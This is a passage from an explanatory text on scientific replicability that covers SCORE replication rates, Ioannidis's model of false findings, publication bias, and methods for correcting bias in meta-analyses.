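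This explanation applies only partly to SCORE's own choice of claims. SCORE excluded non-significant claims, but these were only about one in ten of the claims in its papers. If selection explains much of the fall from 0.25 to 0.10, most of that selection must have happened earlier, when researchers and journals decided what to publish.

SCORE also did not test any published claim that something has no effect, so its rate does not cover such claims. In the cancer project, they passed far more often than positive ones.

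### Disciplines compared

Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the number of papers in each discipline was small.

| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median original r | Median replication r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
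| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Differences this large arise easily by chance (p = 0.76). With 13 papers, the rate for education could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 83%. These data are therefore not a good reason to trust one of these disciplines more than another, though the disciplines may still differ. The 61% from the earlier economics project doesn't contradict SCORE's 42.5% either, because both samples were small and the earlier one contained only laboratory experiments. The Center for Open Science reports in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that no field did consistently better across SCORE's replications and its reanalyses of original data.

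Effect sizes differ more across fields than success rates do. In sociology the typical replication found an r of 0.03, or about a tenth of one percent of shared variation. An association this weak can be statistically significant in a large survey, and sociology's 51% success rate includes some such results.

### New data and existing data

SCORE teams successfully replicated 51.4% of the 66 papers they tested with existing datasets and 47.8% of the 98 they tested with newly collected data. Given the uncertainty, replications with new data could have been anywhere from about a third less likely to a third more likely to succeed than those with existing data.

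The effects shrank less when teams used existing data. The median fell from 0.13 to 0.10, compared with a fall from 0.28 to 0.11 for new data. But the two groups contained different kinds of research, since most replications in education and sociology used existing data and most in business and psychology used new data. The papers that teams checked with existing data had also reported smaller effects, which may have been less exaggerated. The median power to detect an effect three-quarters of the original size was a little lower with existing data, at 84% against 95% for new data.

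This is encouraging for a literature-confined reasoner, although a second dataset may share the confounding of the first.

The Center for Open Science launched the Replicability Project: Health Behavior in April 2025 to repeat studies of health behaviour published from 2015 to 2024. According to the center's *Replicability Project* page, the current round concentrates on existing data, such as long-running surveys and public health databases, and teams receive $750 for each replication they complete. Teams must plan for 90% power to detect the original effect and register their plans in advance. The deadline is 1 December 2026, and the full results are due that month.

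Early results come from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which asked teams to forecast outcomes for 46 of the project's claims. Of the 41 replications finished, 46% had succeeded, compared with 52% and 55% for the SCORE claims in the two earlier rounds. With so few claims, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 32% to 61%, so the result is compatible with SCORE's. The claims whose replications finished first may also differ from the rest.

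### Do failures reflect a change of context?

In 2016, Daniel Gilbert, Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson argued in *Science* that the psychology project's data were consistent with high replicability, partly because some replications differed greatly from the originals. One original study had measured Americans' attitudes towards African Americans, but the replicators used Italian participants. Another had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, but the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. Replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, against 15.4% when they had not.

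Gilbert and his co-authors also thought that single replications were too weak. In the first Many Labs project, about 36 groups each tested the same 13 effects. Their pooled data confirmed 85% of the effects, but only 34% of the individual groups' estimates fell within the original confidence interval. The two percentages are based on different measures, though. Under the second, an estimate far larger than the original counts as a failure, and several of the effects did come out larger.

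Members of the Open Science Collaboration replied in the same issue that the critique rested on statistical misconceptions and a selective reading of correlations. For instance, scientists who privately doubted a finding may have been slower to endorse an attempt to repeat it, which could also explain the endorsement figures. The members concluded that the data could be read optimistically or pessimistically but justified neither reading.

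Later experiments tested the critics' two main explanations, flawed replication plans and low power. Many Labs 5 (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) took ten studies from the psychology project whose original researchers had raised concerns about the replication plan beforehand. Only one of the ten had replicated. The team revised the plans with expert reviewers, then ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Low power cannot explain the 13 failures in Many Labs 2 either, because thousands of people took part in each test.

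Many Labs 2 also measured how much effects vary from place to place. Only 11 of the 28 effects varied more between sites than chance would predict, and most of those were among the largest effects. For all but one, the standard deviation of the true effect between sites was about 0.20 or less in standardised units, and for most it was near 0.10 or below. An effect that averages 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10 would almost never reach 0.60 at any site. If ordinary differences between laboratories were hiding strong effects, some sites should have found them, but the results for most of the failed findings did not vary in that way.

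This evidence is limited because sites that share a protocol also share its mistakes. If the protocol omits a detail that an effect needs, every site will omit it too, and the uniform results will be falsely reassuring. The passage of time can also make it unclear which details matter. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American politics that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replicator could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the effect occurs. Questions short enough to use at sites around the world may also depend less on context than field research does.

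It has also proved difficult to judge from the text how much a finding depends on context. Van Bavel and colleagues (2016) had raters score how far each topic in the psychology project depended on time, place or culture, and topics with higher scores replicated somewhat less often (r = −0.23). Inbar (2016) replied that the scores mostly separated social from cognitive psychology. About 25% of the social studies had replicated, compared with 50% of the cognitive ones, and within each field the scores were no longer associated with replication.

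Disputes over failed replications often concern a detail missing from the original paper. Camerer and colleagues repeated a study by Sparrow and co-workers on whether hard questions make people think of computers. They had to build the task from the paper and its supplement because nobody from the original team answered their requests. After the replication failed, the original team explained that participants should have memorised a new six-digit number for each word, whereas the replicators had used one number throughout. Camerer and colleagues thought this was an unlikely cause but could not rule it out. They reanalysed their data to check two other differences, the number of trials and the treatment of mistakes, and neither changed the result.

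### What a rate near one half says about one paper

The share of claims that are true, meaning only that an effect exists in the stated direction, can differ from SCORE's 49% success rate. If an effect is absent, a replication has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the expected direction. If the replications had 90% power to detect the effects that do exist, about 53% of the claims must be true to produce SCORE's result. If the real effects are typically as small as an r of 0.10, a sample of 545 has only about 65% power, and the share of true claims rises to about 75%.

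An even chance of replication is a fair starting estimate for a reader who knows only that a paper reports a positive finding and comes from the kind of journal SCORE sampled. The estimate fits other papers less well. SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, and many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, which may have improved later work. Claims from obscure journals, or claims that would take a decade to test, could be either more or less reliable.

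If a conclusion depends on three findings and each has an independent 50% chance of holding up, all three will hold up only one time in eight. Someone who treats each published result as settled will make confident errors. Tyner and colleagues consider overconfidence, rather than failure to replicate itself, to be the problem that needs solving.

Most readers can judge a finding by more than where it was published. In SCORE, larger original effects tended to have larger replication effects (rank correlation 0.43), and people who assessed the claims forecast the outcomes correctly about three-quarters of the time. Readers can also discount the reported effect size. Multiplying every published correlation by 0.4 would be about right for the median paper but wrong for many others, because some effects replicate at nearly full strength while others disappear or change direction.

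## Why a record of significant results overstates what is true

Some published findings would fail to replicate even if every researcher worked carefully and honestly, because some false ideas pass a significance test by chance and journals mostly publish significant results.

### The probability that a significant finding is true

Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. The prior probability, or the chance that an idea is true before it is tested, is then 10%. If every study has 80% power, 80 of the 100 true ideas will produce a significant result. So will about 45 of the 900 false ideas, because the conventional significance threshold has a 5% false positive rate. The positive predictive value, or the chance that a reported positive finding is true, is therefore 80 out of 125, or 64%.

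With 20% power, only 20 true ideas produce a significant result, but about 45 false ones still do, and the positive predictive value falls to 20/65, or 31%. Low power makes scientists miss true effects, and it also makes the significant results they do get less credible. The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation widely known. It expresses the prior as R, the ratio of true to false ideas among those tested, which is 1 to 9 in the example. Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that the formula is simpler in odds. The odds that a significant finding is true are R multiplied by the power divided by 0.05, so a significant result multiplies the odds by 16 at 80% power and by 4 at 20% power.

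The prior matters most when researchers test very many ideas. Ioannidis gives the example of a study that tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia, when only about ten are really linked. With 60% power, a significant result raises the probability that a variant is linked from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of links that early genetic studies reported between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

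### Ioannidis's bias term

The calculation so far assumes that false ideas produce significant results only by chance. Ioannidis added a term, u, for the share of analyses that should have given no finding but that researchers report as findings because of how they designed, analysed or presented the study. With u at 0.10 and 80% power, 2 of the 20 true ideas that missed significance become findings, and so do about 86 of the 855 false ideas that missed it. That makes 82 true findings and about 131 false ones, a positive predictive value of 39%.

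| Power | No bias | u = 0.10 | u = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| 20% | 31% | 18% | 13% |

Larger samples can't overcome this kind of bias. Even with no chance errors, the positive predictive value can't exceed R/(R + u), which is 53% in this example when u is 0.10.

Ioannidis calculated the probability that a significant finding is true in several kinds of research, using values he chose for the pre-study odds (R), power and bias (u). The probability was 85% for a well-conducted randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, and 20% for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology. He concluded that most findings are false for most research designs and fields.

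### How analysis choices create false positives

Ordinary decisions about data account for part of u. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher measures five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is about 23%. Reporting only that outcome has the same effect as a u of about 0.19. The inflation is smaller if the outcomes are correlated. Repeated testing also raises the false positive rate, to about 14% for a researcher who tests at five evenly spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result.

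A researcher can raise the chance of a false positive while running only one test. Suppose a drug appears to help the men in a trial, so the researcher tests only the men, but would have tested only the women if they had seemed to benefit. The paper accurately reports one test with a p-value below 0.05, but the procedure had nearly a 10% chance of producing a false positive. For this reason, Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that knowing which analyses researchers ran is not enough to make a p-value valid. Readers also need to know which analyses the researchers would have run on different data. A plan registered in advance can supply that information, but the paper alone usually does not.

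### Why significant effects from small studies are too large

Selecting significant results also exaggerates real effects, as with the correlation of 0.15 that appeared as 0.20, and the exaggeration is much greater when power is low. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points on average, and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15 points. A trial with 35 patients in each group has about 20% power. Its estimate varies so much by chance that only an observed difference above about 7 points is significant, so every significant trial of this size overstates the benefit. The average drop in these significant trials is about 9 points, more than twice the true figure. With 220 patients in each group, power rises to about 80%, and the average drop in significant trials is about 4.5 points.

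Gelman calls this selection the "statistical significance filter". In *P-values can't be trusted except when used to argue that p-values can't* (2013), he writes that the exaggeration can be well over tenfold when true effects are small.

A reader can tell from a small sample that a significant estimate is probably too high, but calculating how much too high requires knowing the true effect, which the study was meant to find. Gelman and Carlin published software for such calculations in 2014. They wrote that their goal was more to give researchers a sense of how large the errors can be than to provide a tool for routine use (quoted in Lakens, 2025, *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*).

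### Unpublished null results

Publication bias makes positive results more likely to be published than null ones. Researchers contribute to it by not writing up null results, and editors by rejecting them. As a result, most published findings are positive. Sterling found in 1959 that 97% of articles using significance tests in four journals supported the hypothesis under test, and a 2010 analysis found that the figure was above 92% in psychology and psychiatry, according to *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes a study of 1,915 articles on markers for predicting the course of cancer, in which more than 90% reported positive results and fewer than 1.5% were purely negative.

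If only 10% of tested ideas were true, studies had 80% power, and every result were published, about 12.5% of published results would be positive. If 90% are positive, either researchers mostly test true ideas with high power, or most null results are missing from the record. We can't tell which from the percentage of positive papers alone.

Regulators' records can. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 38 positive studies, researchers published 37 as positive. Of the 24 negative ones, they published three as negative and another five as positive. Those five are a rare direct measurement of something close to Ioannidis's u, and they put it at about 0.2. If researchers published trials of a completely ineffective drug in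 the same pattern, about two-thirds of the published trials would be positive. (The antidepressants themselves were not in that position, because far more than 5% of their trials were positive before any selection.)

### How a false claim becomes accepted

In the simple formula, missing null results do not change the positive predictive value of a single significant finding. Their absence does more harm as evidence accumulates, because null results would correct an early false positive. Nissen and colleagues modelled how this leads a community to accept a false claim as fact, which they call canonisation.

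In the model, researchers test a single claim repeatedly. Each test has a 5% chance of a positive result if the claim is false and, in one version, an 80% chance if it is true. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers start by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true and update after each paper, mistakenly assuming that journals publish everything. Once their confidence passes an upper limit, such as 99.9%, they treat the claim as fact and nobody tests it again. If their confidence falls below 0.1%, they reject the claim.

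With these numbers, each positive paper multiplies readers' odds that a claim is true by 16, and each negative paper divides them by 4.75. Three positive papers in a row are enough for canonisation. Almost all true claims are canonised, but the outcome for false claims depends on how often negative results are published. By the model's formulas, if negative results are less than about 9% as likely to be published as positive ones, the average paper about a false claim makes readers more confident in it. If tests miss a true effect 40% of the time instead of 20%, Nissen and colleagues find that a false claim is likely to become accepted unless that figure is at least 20%. In the antidepressant studies, it was a little over 10%.

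Asking for more evidence does not solve this, because when the average paper moves readers away from the truth, a stricter standard makes them read more of these papers before deciding. Flexible analysis makes the problem worse. If readers assume a 5% false positive rate but the real rate is 25%, negative results have to be published about 59% as often as positive ones to keep the average paper from misleading readers.

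The model may be too pessimistic, because journals often welcome a null result that contradicts a popular claim. When Nissen and colleagues added this effect, far fewer false claims were accepted in many scenarios, though some still were. In evolutionary ecology, the first papers on whether symmetrical animals have more mating success all reported strong associations, and null results later appeared in growing numbers. But errors can also survive for a long time, and *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* gives the example of widespread but mistaken claims about the role of stress in causing ulcers. The model Nissen and colleagues used is also too optimistic in treating each test as independent, since the many papers on MELK shared a faulty method.

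The readers in the model also ignore publication bias, which a better reasoner could correct for. Suppose negative results are published a tenth as often as positive ones. About 34% of the published papers on a false claim will then be positive, compared with about 98% for a true claim. A reader who knows this should multiply the odds that the claim is true by only about 2.8 for each positive paper, and divide them by about 27 for each negative one. For a claim with a prior of 10%, three positive papers and no negative ones would justify about 72% confidence, whereas a reader who ignored the bias would be 99.8% confident. This correction works only if the reader knows the publication rate, and Nissen and colleagues think it is usually impossible to estimate that rate accurately for a particular field.

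### Objections to "most published findings are false"

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature*, agreed that medicine contains more false findings than many people suspect, but denied that Ioannidis had proved that most medical findings are false. In his examples, findings are more likely true than false only for study designs to which he gave a prior probability of at least 50%. Goodman and Greenland attributed this to two features of his model.

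First, he treats all significant results alike. For a study with 80% power, learning only that p is below 0.05 multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 16. But a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies them by just 2.7, and one of 0.001 by 99. If the idea had a prior probability of 10%, a p-value of 0.05 would raise it to 23%, and one of 0.001 would raise it to 92%.

The second is the size and breadth of u. Setting it at 0.30 raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 34%, and a significant result then multiplies the odds that an effect is real by only 2.6. Goodman and Greenland also object that u treats different practices as equally harmful. Suppose a heart drug has no significant effect on deaths but clearly improves heart function. A paper that emphasises heart function may still report its results accurately, unlike one that manipulates the data on deaths. They think u fits only manipulation,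 and there was little evidence of how often that happens.

Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold and that his examples put the probability of a positive finding being true anywhere from 0.1% to 85%, so he had not claimed that evidence can never be convincing. Almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which are only modest evidence. This answers part of the first objection. But a stricter threshold helps little when bias (u) is large, because the probability that a finding is true cannot exceed R/(R + u), so the dispute depends mostly on how common serious bias is.

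They also disagreed about popular fields. Ioannidis argued that findings are less likely to be true when more teams pursue them, and Goodman and Greenland called this a fallacy. Each side is right about a different quantity. If ten teams test each of the 1,000 ideas at 80% power, 64% of the positive results are still true. But 40% of the false ideas have at least one positive result, so only 22% of the ideas with any positive result are true. A reader who sees every study can easily tell true ideas from false ones, since true ideas average eight positive results out of ten and false ideas average 0.5. The reader loses that information if a team's result is hard to publish unless it is the first or the most striking.

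Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to estimate the share of significant results that are false positives from data rather than assumptions. They collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of papers in five leading medical journals from 2000 to 2010. When there is no effect, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas real effects produce more p-values close to zero. By fitting a mixture of these two patterns, they estimated that 14% of the significant results were false positives.

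NeuWrite West's *Are most published research findings false?* reports that Ioannidis described Jager and Leek's paper as combining automated scripts with "wrong methods and unreliable data", and that Gelman and Keith O'Rourke called the attempt "hopeless". The main weakness is the assumption that the p-values of false positives are evenly spread. In a simulation where researchers ran 20 tests and reported only the smallest p-value, Jager and Leek's method underestimated the rate of false positives, though by less when that rate was low. The method takes its p-values from abstracts, which tend to contain a paper's best results. It also counts a confounded association, like the one between MELK and fast-growing tumours, as a true positive because the association exists.

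A different calculation gave a similar answer. In *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023), Schimmack and Bartoš estimated how many tests would have been significant before selection, and used this to calculate the largest possible share of false positives among the significant results. An earlier draft, *Most published results in medical journals are not false* (2021), estimated that 30% of tests would have been significant and that at most 13% of significant results were false positives. If 300 of 1,000 tests are significant, the number of false positives is largest when the tests detect every true effect. About 737 of the ideas tested would then be false, and 5% of those, about 37, would give significant results. That is 12% of the 300. The limit also depends on false ideas succeeding only 5% of the time, and flexible analysis can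 raise that rate.

Leek still thought it unlikely that most published research is false, but acknowledged in *Is most science false?* (2013) that the answer probably varies with the field, the type of journal and the definition of "false". Gelman rejects dividing findings into true and false. In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), he argues that statistical claims are only loosely connected to scientific hypotheses. For example, almost any two groups of parents will differ slightly in the proportion of boys among their children, so the claim that some difference exists is almost uninformative. Jager and Leek's method would likewise count a drug's reported effect as true even if the real effect were a tenth of that size.

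### What a reader can recover

Most of the inputs to these calculations are assumed or only partly measured.

| Input | Source of its value |
|---|---|
| Significance threshold | Known by convention, usually 5% |
| Real false positive rate | Rarely known, because it depends on analyses the paper may not mention |
| Power | Calculated from the sample size and an assumed true effect |
| Prior probability | Assumed, or inferred from replication results |
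| u and the publication rate of null results | Measured in a few areas where a regulator or register lists every study, assumed elsewhere |

Replication results narrow the range for the share of tested ideas that were true, but they don't determine it, because the share also depends on bias. If 53% to 75% of SCORE's claims are true, then at 80% power and with no bias, 7% to 16% of the ideas researchers tested were true. With bias (u) at 0.10, the share would be 17% to 35%. A reader therefore can't tell from the replication rate whether a field tests unlikely ideas with little bias or likelier ideas with more bias.

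Even so, a reader can apply an average discount based on a field's replication results without separating the inputs. They can then raise the estimate for a large study with a very small p-value and lower it for a small study with a p-value just under 0.05, provided the researchers did not choose the analysis to suit the result.

That adjustment is much less useful when true effects are rare. *Noisy Hypotheses in the Age of Discovery Science* (Arias-Castro, 2016) shows that as false ideas increasingly outnumber true ones, the true ones become impossible to identify reliably, even without bias. In the schizophrenia example, a typical real variant would have a p-value of about 0.027, and about 2,700 variants with no link to the disease would have smaller ones. No reanalysis of those p-values could pick out the ten real variants. Finding them would take a larger sample or other evidence about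 what the genes do.

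## What happens when findings from many papers are combined

A reader who cannot run a larger study can try to combine findings from existing papers instead. Whether this helps depends on how the findings fit together. They may form a chain, where the conclusion depends on every finding being right, or a pool, where each finding can support or undermine the same claim.

### Chains and pools

A drug programme depends on several claims all being true. For MELK, tumours had to depend on the protein, the inhibitor had to block it, patients had to tolerate the inhibitor, and the benefit had to be large enough to matter. If four such claims each have an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%.

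Combining findings can make a weak step more reliable. If a claim has a 50% chance of being true, confirmation by an independent study with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate raises that chance to about 94%. If all four steps in the chain were confirmed this way, the conclusion would have about a 78% chance of being true instead of 6%.

That result assumes the papers are independent. If they have a shared error, such as several laboratories using the same unselective inhibitor, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the error would let a false claim pass the second test half the time, a confirmation raises the probability that the claim is true only from 50% to about 62%. The probability that all four steps in the chain are true is then only about 14%.

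Combining more papers does not help if they share the same fault. If there is a 10% chance that one fault would give every study of a false claim a positive result, no amount of agreement can raise the claim's probability from 50% to more than about 86%. Five positive results out of five would leave it lower, at about 77%, because studies with 80% power should sometimes miss a true effect. The lack of negative results is informative only if journals publish them. Dependence between findings helps when a chain of reasoning needs all of them to be right. If four findings each have a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 50% if they are all right or all wrong together, compared with about 6% if they are independent.

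Small biases also add up when they all favor the same result. Chance errors tend to cancel out as studies are added, but a shared bias does not, and the larger combined sample makes it more likely to produce a statistically significant result. Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) studied internal meta-analysis, in which researchers pool the experiments within one paper. They found that if flexible analysis raises the false positive rate of a single study to only 8%, it raises the rate for ten pooled studies to 83%.

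### Meta-analyses and large replications

Meta-analysis is the usual way to pool studies. The analyst converts each result to a common scale and takes a weighted average, giving more weight to studies with smaller standard errors. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance from one sample to the next. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every study measures the same effect. A random-effects analysis lets the true effect differ between studies, which gives small studies more weight than they would have in a fixed-effect analysis.

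Analysts also make mistakes when they combine findings. Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, tried to recompute 500 of the effect sizes used in 33 meta-analyses. They could not reproduce 224, mostly because the analysts had not explained how they chose or calculated the figures. This led to only small discrepancies in the overall results of 13 meta-analyses.

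Faults in the studies themselves matter much more. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) identified 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication by many laboratories, which had registered their plan in advance. These replications give precise estimates that are free of publication bias. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 effects, and the meta-analytic effects were on average almost three times as large as the replication effects. For seven of the 15, a random-effects meta-analysis found a significant effect but the replication did not.

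Meta-analyses can still be useful despite Kvarven and colleagues' results. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same 15 pairs of meta-analyses and replications and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two sets of estimates. A reader could therefore rank the 15 effects fairly well from the literature, and could also use the best-fitting line to correct their sizes. That line predicts a replication effect of 0.8 times the meta-analytic effect, minus 0.18, so a meta-analytic effect of 0.4 would predict a replication effect of 0.14. But 15 pairs are few, and the line may not fit topics outside experimental psychology.

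Lewis and colleagues also doubt that publication bias explains the whole gap. They tested the worst case of such bias by removing every significant result in the expected direction and pooling only the rest. This should underestimate the effect, since studies that miss significance by chance tend to understate it. In the 13 meta-analyses where the test was possible and the pooled effect was larger than the replication effect, the average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In eight of the 13, the new estimate was still larger than the replication effect.

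They suggest that researchers tailor materials to their own participants, whereas a project with many laboratories uses one standard version. For example, one study asked British non-Muslim students to imagine meeting a British Muslim, and 34 of the 35 replication sites, which were spread over nine countries, also used Muslims as the unfamiliar group. In Lewis's work on how people learn categories, a first replication found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After she and a colleague corrected several small departures from the original method, the effect was 0.71.

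Tailoring probably does not explain most of the gap, because in Many Labs 5, plans revised by experts did no better than the old ones. Another possibility is that the worst-case test misses some bias. It assumes that selection depends only on whether a result is significant, but if a researcher nudges an estimate upward and it still falls short of significance, the test keeps the exaggerated result.

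### How corrections for bias work

Statisticians have proposed many ways to undo publication bias using only the published results. Each one needs an assumption about what the complete set of results would look like.

Trim-and-fill is a method of adjusting a meta-analysis for missing studies. It starts from a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster, which gives the plot its funnel shape. If one side has too few studies, the method trims the most extreme results from the other side, estimates the centre, then restores the trimmed results and adds their mirror images to fill the gap. It assumes that the full set is symmetrical and that the missing studies have the most unfavourable effects. Journals, however, mostly select on significance rather than on the size of the effect. Symmetry is also hard to judge when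 the funnel contains few studies, and the median meta-analysis in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical reviews, pools only three effect sizes, according to *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*.

Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so selecting for significant results inflates their published effects. PET-PEESE (precision-effect test and precision-effect estimate with standard error) corrects for this by fitting a line through the results and extending it to estimate the effect that a study with no sampling error would find. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.3 report an average effect of 0.6, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 report 0.2. PET fits the line to the standard errors and gives an effect of zero, while PEESE fits it to their squares and gives 0.15. PET is the right model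 if there is no effect and PEESE is the better approximation if there is one, so the analyst uses PEESE only if the PET estimate differs significantly from zero. The method assumes that selection is the only reason small studies report larger effects. If researchers plan small studies where they expect strong effects, PET-PEESE will correct for a real difference as if it were bias.

Selection models estimate how likely journals are to publish results with different p-values, then give more weight to under-represented results. For example, if 30 significant studies have an average effect of 0.5 and 10 non-significant studies of the same size have an average of 0.1, the plain average is 0.4. If significant results were five times as likely to be published, the 10 non-significant studies represent 50, and the corrected average is 0.25.

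The publication rate has to be estimated from the data, which Andrews and Kasy do in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019) by comparing precise and imprecise studies. If journals published everything, imprecise studies would find the same effects on average as precise ones, with more scatter, so a shortage of non-significant results among them shows how many are missing. This works if true effects are unrelated to a study's precision and if the chance of publication changes only at the p-value thresholds set in the model. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) describes such models as an almost perfect account of publication bias but notes that p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, is much harder to model.

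### How well the corrections work

Carter, Schönbrodt, Gervais and Hilgard (2019) compared the main methods on simulated literatures, in which the true effect is known. No method was reliable in all conditions. They advised psychologists to report results from several methods and to say when each one would fail.

*Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* shows how hard it can be to follow that advice. In goal priming, incidental cues such as words or pictures are thought to prompt people to pursue a goal without noticing. A random-effects analysis of the field studies gave an effect of 0.64. The researchers then used simulations by Carter and his co-authors to look for methods whose false positive rate stayed below 20% in every plausible condition, and found only two, PET and a three-parameter selection model. PET gave an effect of −0.71, which would mean that priming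 backfires badly, while the selection model gave 0.30, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two methods that did not meet the criterion, trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE, gave 0.40 and 0.03. The most defensible conclusion is that the published studies cannot settle whether the effect exists.

The large replications make it possible to test corrections on real literatures. In *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) applied 13 corrections to the 15 pairs that Kvarven and colleagues had collected. One was their own, RoBMA, which fits 36 models with different assumptions about bias and weights each by how well it predicts the data. The table gives results for some of the methods. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the corrected effect and the replication effect, in standardised units.

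| Method | Average effect, relative to the replication | Typical error | Found an effect where the replication did not | Missed an effect the replication found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random effects, no correction | 2.6 times | 0.31 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.3 times | 0.26 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Andrews and Kasy, simpler model | 2.4 times | 0.26 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
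| PET-PEESE | 1.3 times | 0.26 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| RoBMA | 1.2 times | 0.16 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 8 |

PET-PEESE removes most of the exaggeration on average, but it is often far off in individual cases and misses half of the real effects. That is why Kvarven and colleagues, who tested it alongside trim-and-fill and the three-parameter model, concluded that corrections do not substantively improve meta-analysis. A more flexible version of Andrews and Kasy's model gave estimates closest to the replications on average, at 1.04 times their size, but it produced them for only five of the 15 pairs.

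RoBMA did best mainly because it classed the evidence as too weak to decide either way for 12 of the 15 effects, including six of the eight that the replications confirmed. Bartoš and colleagues think this is the correct reading of the literature. It means that someone reasoning only from the literature often cannot tell whether an effect exists, even after years of published experiments on it.

Newer simulations gave similar results. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) ran the methods on the same simulated data, taken from four earlier studies. For almost every method except RoBMA, a significant pooled effect was nearly as likely when the true effect was zero as when there was a real effect, so it was very weak evidence that an effect existed. A non-significant pooled effect was fairly good evidence that there was no effect. Bartoš helped to develop RoBMA, so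 its good results in both comparisons need independent checking.

The benchmark also showed that p-uniform\*, a newer selection model, behaved erratically when a simulated literature contained few or no non-significant results, because it had too little data to estimate the publication rate. The correction therefore works worst when publication bias is most severe.

Experts still disagree about PET-PEESE, a method of correcting meta-analyses for selection bias. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* (2025) says the method anticipated the failure to replicate ego depletion, the claim that self-control runs down with use, and concludes that it effectively removes selection bias in typical correlational research in psychology. *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)*, published by Replication Index in 2025, objects that the simulations by Carter and his co-authors assumed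 unrealistic sample sizes for psychology, and gives a scenario in which PET estimates a true effect of 0.2 as −0.4. Both can be right, since the method depends on having studies of very different sizes, which only some fields have.

### Candidate genes for depression

Before researchers could scan the whole genome cheaply, they picked genes that seemed biologically relevant to depression and compared them in people with and without the illness. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 they had tested almost 200 genes, often in several groups of people, and that the results seldom agreed from one group to another. Analysts had pooled the results for 26 genes and found significant associations with depression for seven, when chance alone would have produced one or two.

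The best-known candidate was a variant of the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. Five meta-analyses gave odds ratios between 1.05 and 1.20, meaning that the odds of depression were 5% to 20% higher with one version of the gene. Three of the five were statistically significant, including the largest, which pooled 39 studies with 6,836 patients and gave an odds ratio of 1.09 (p = 0.007). A reader relying on these pooled results would have concluded that the variant had a small but real effect.

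Border and colleagues (2019) then tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes in samples of between about 62,000 and 443,000 people, which were large enough that they were unlikely to miss an odds ratio of 1.09. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants affected depression, either directly or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. As a set, the candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* treats the result as further reason to move away from candidate-gene studies in psychiatry.

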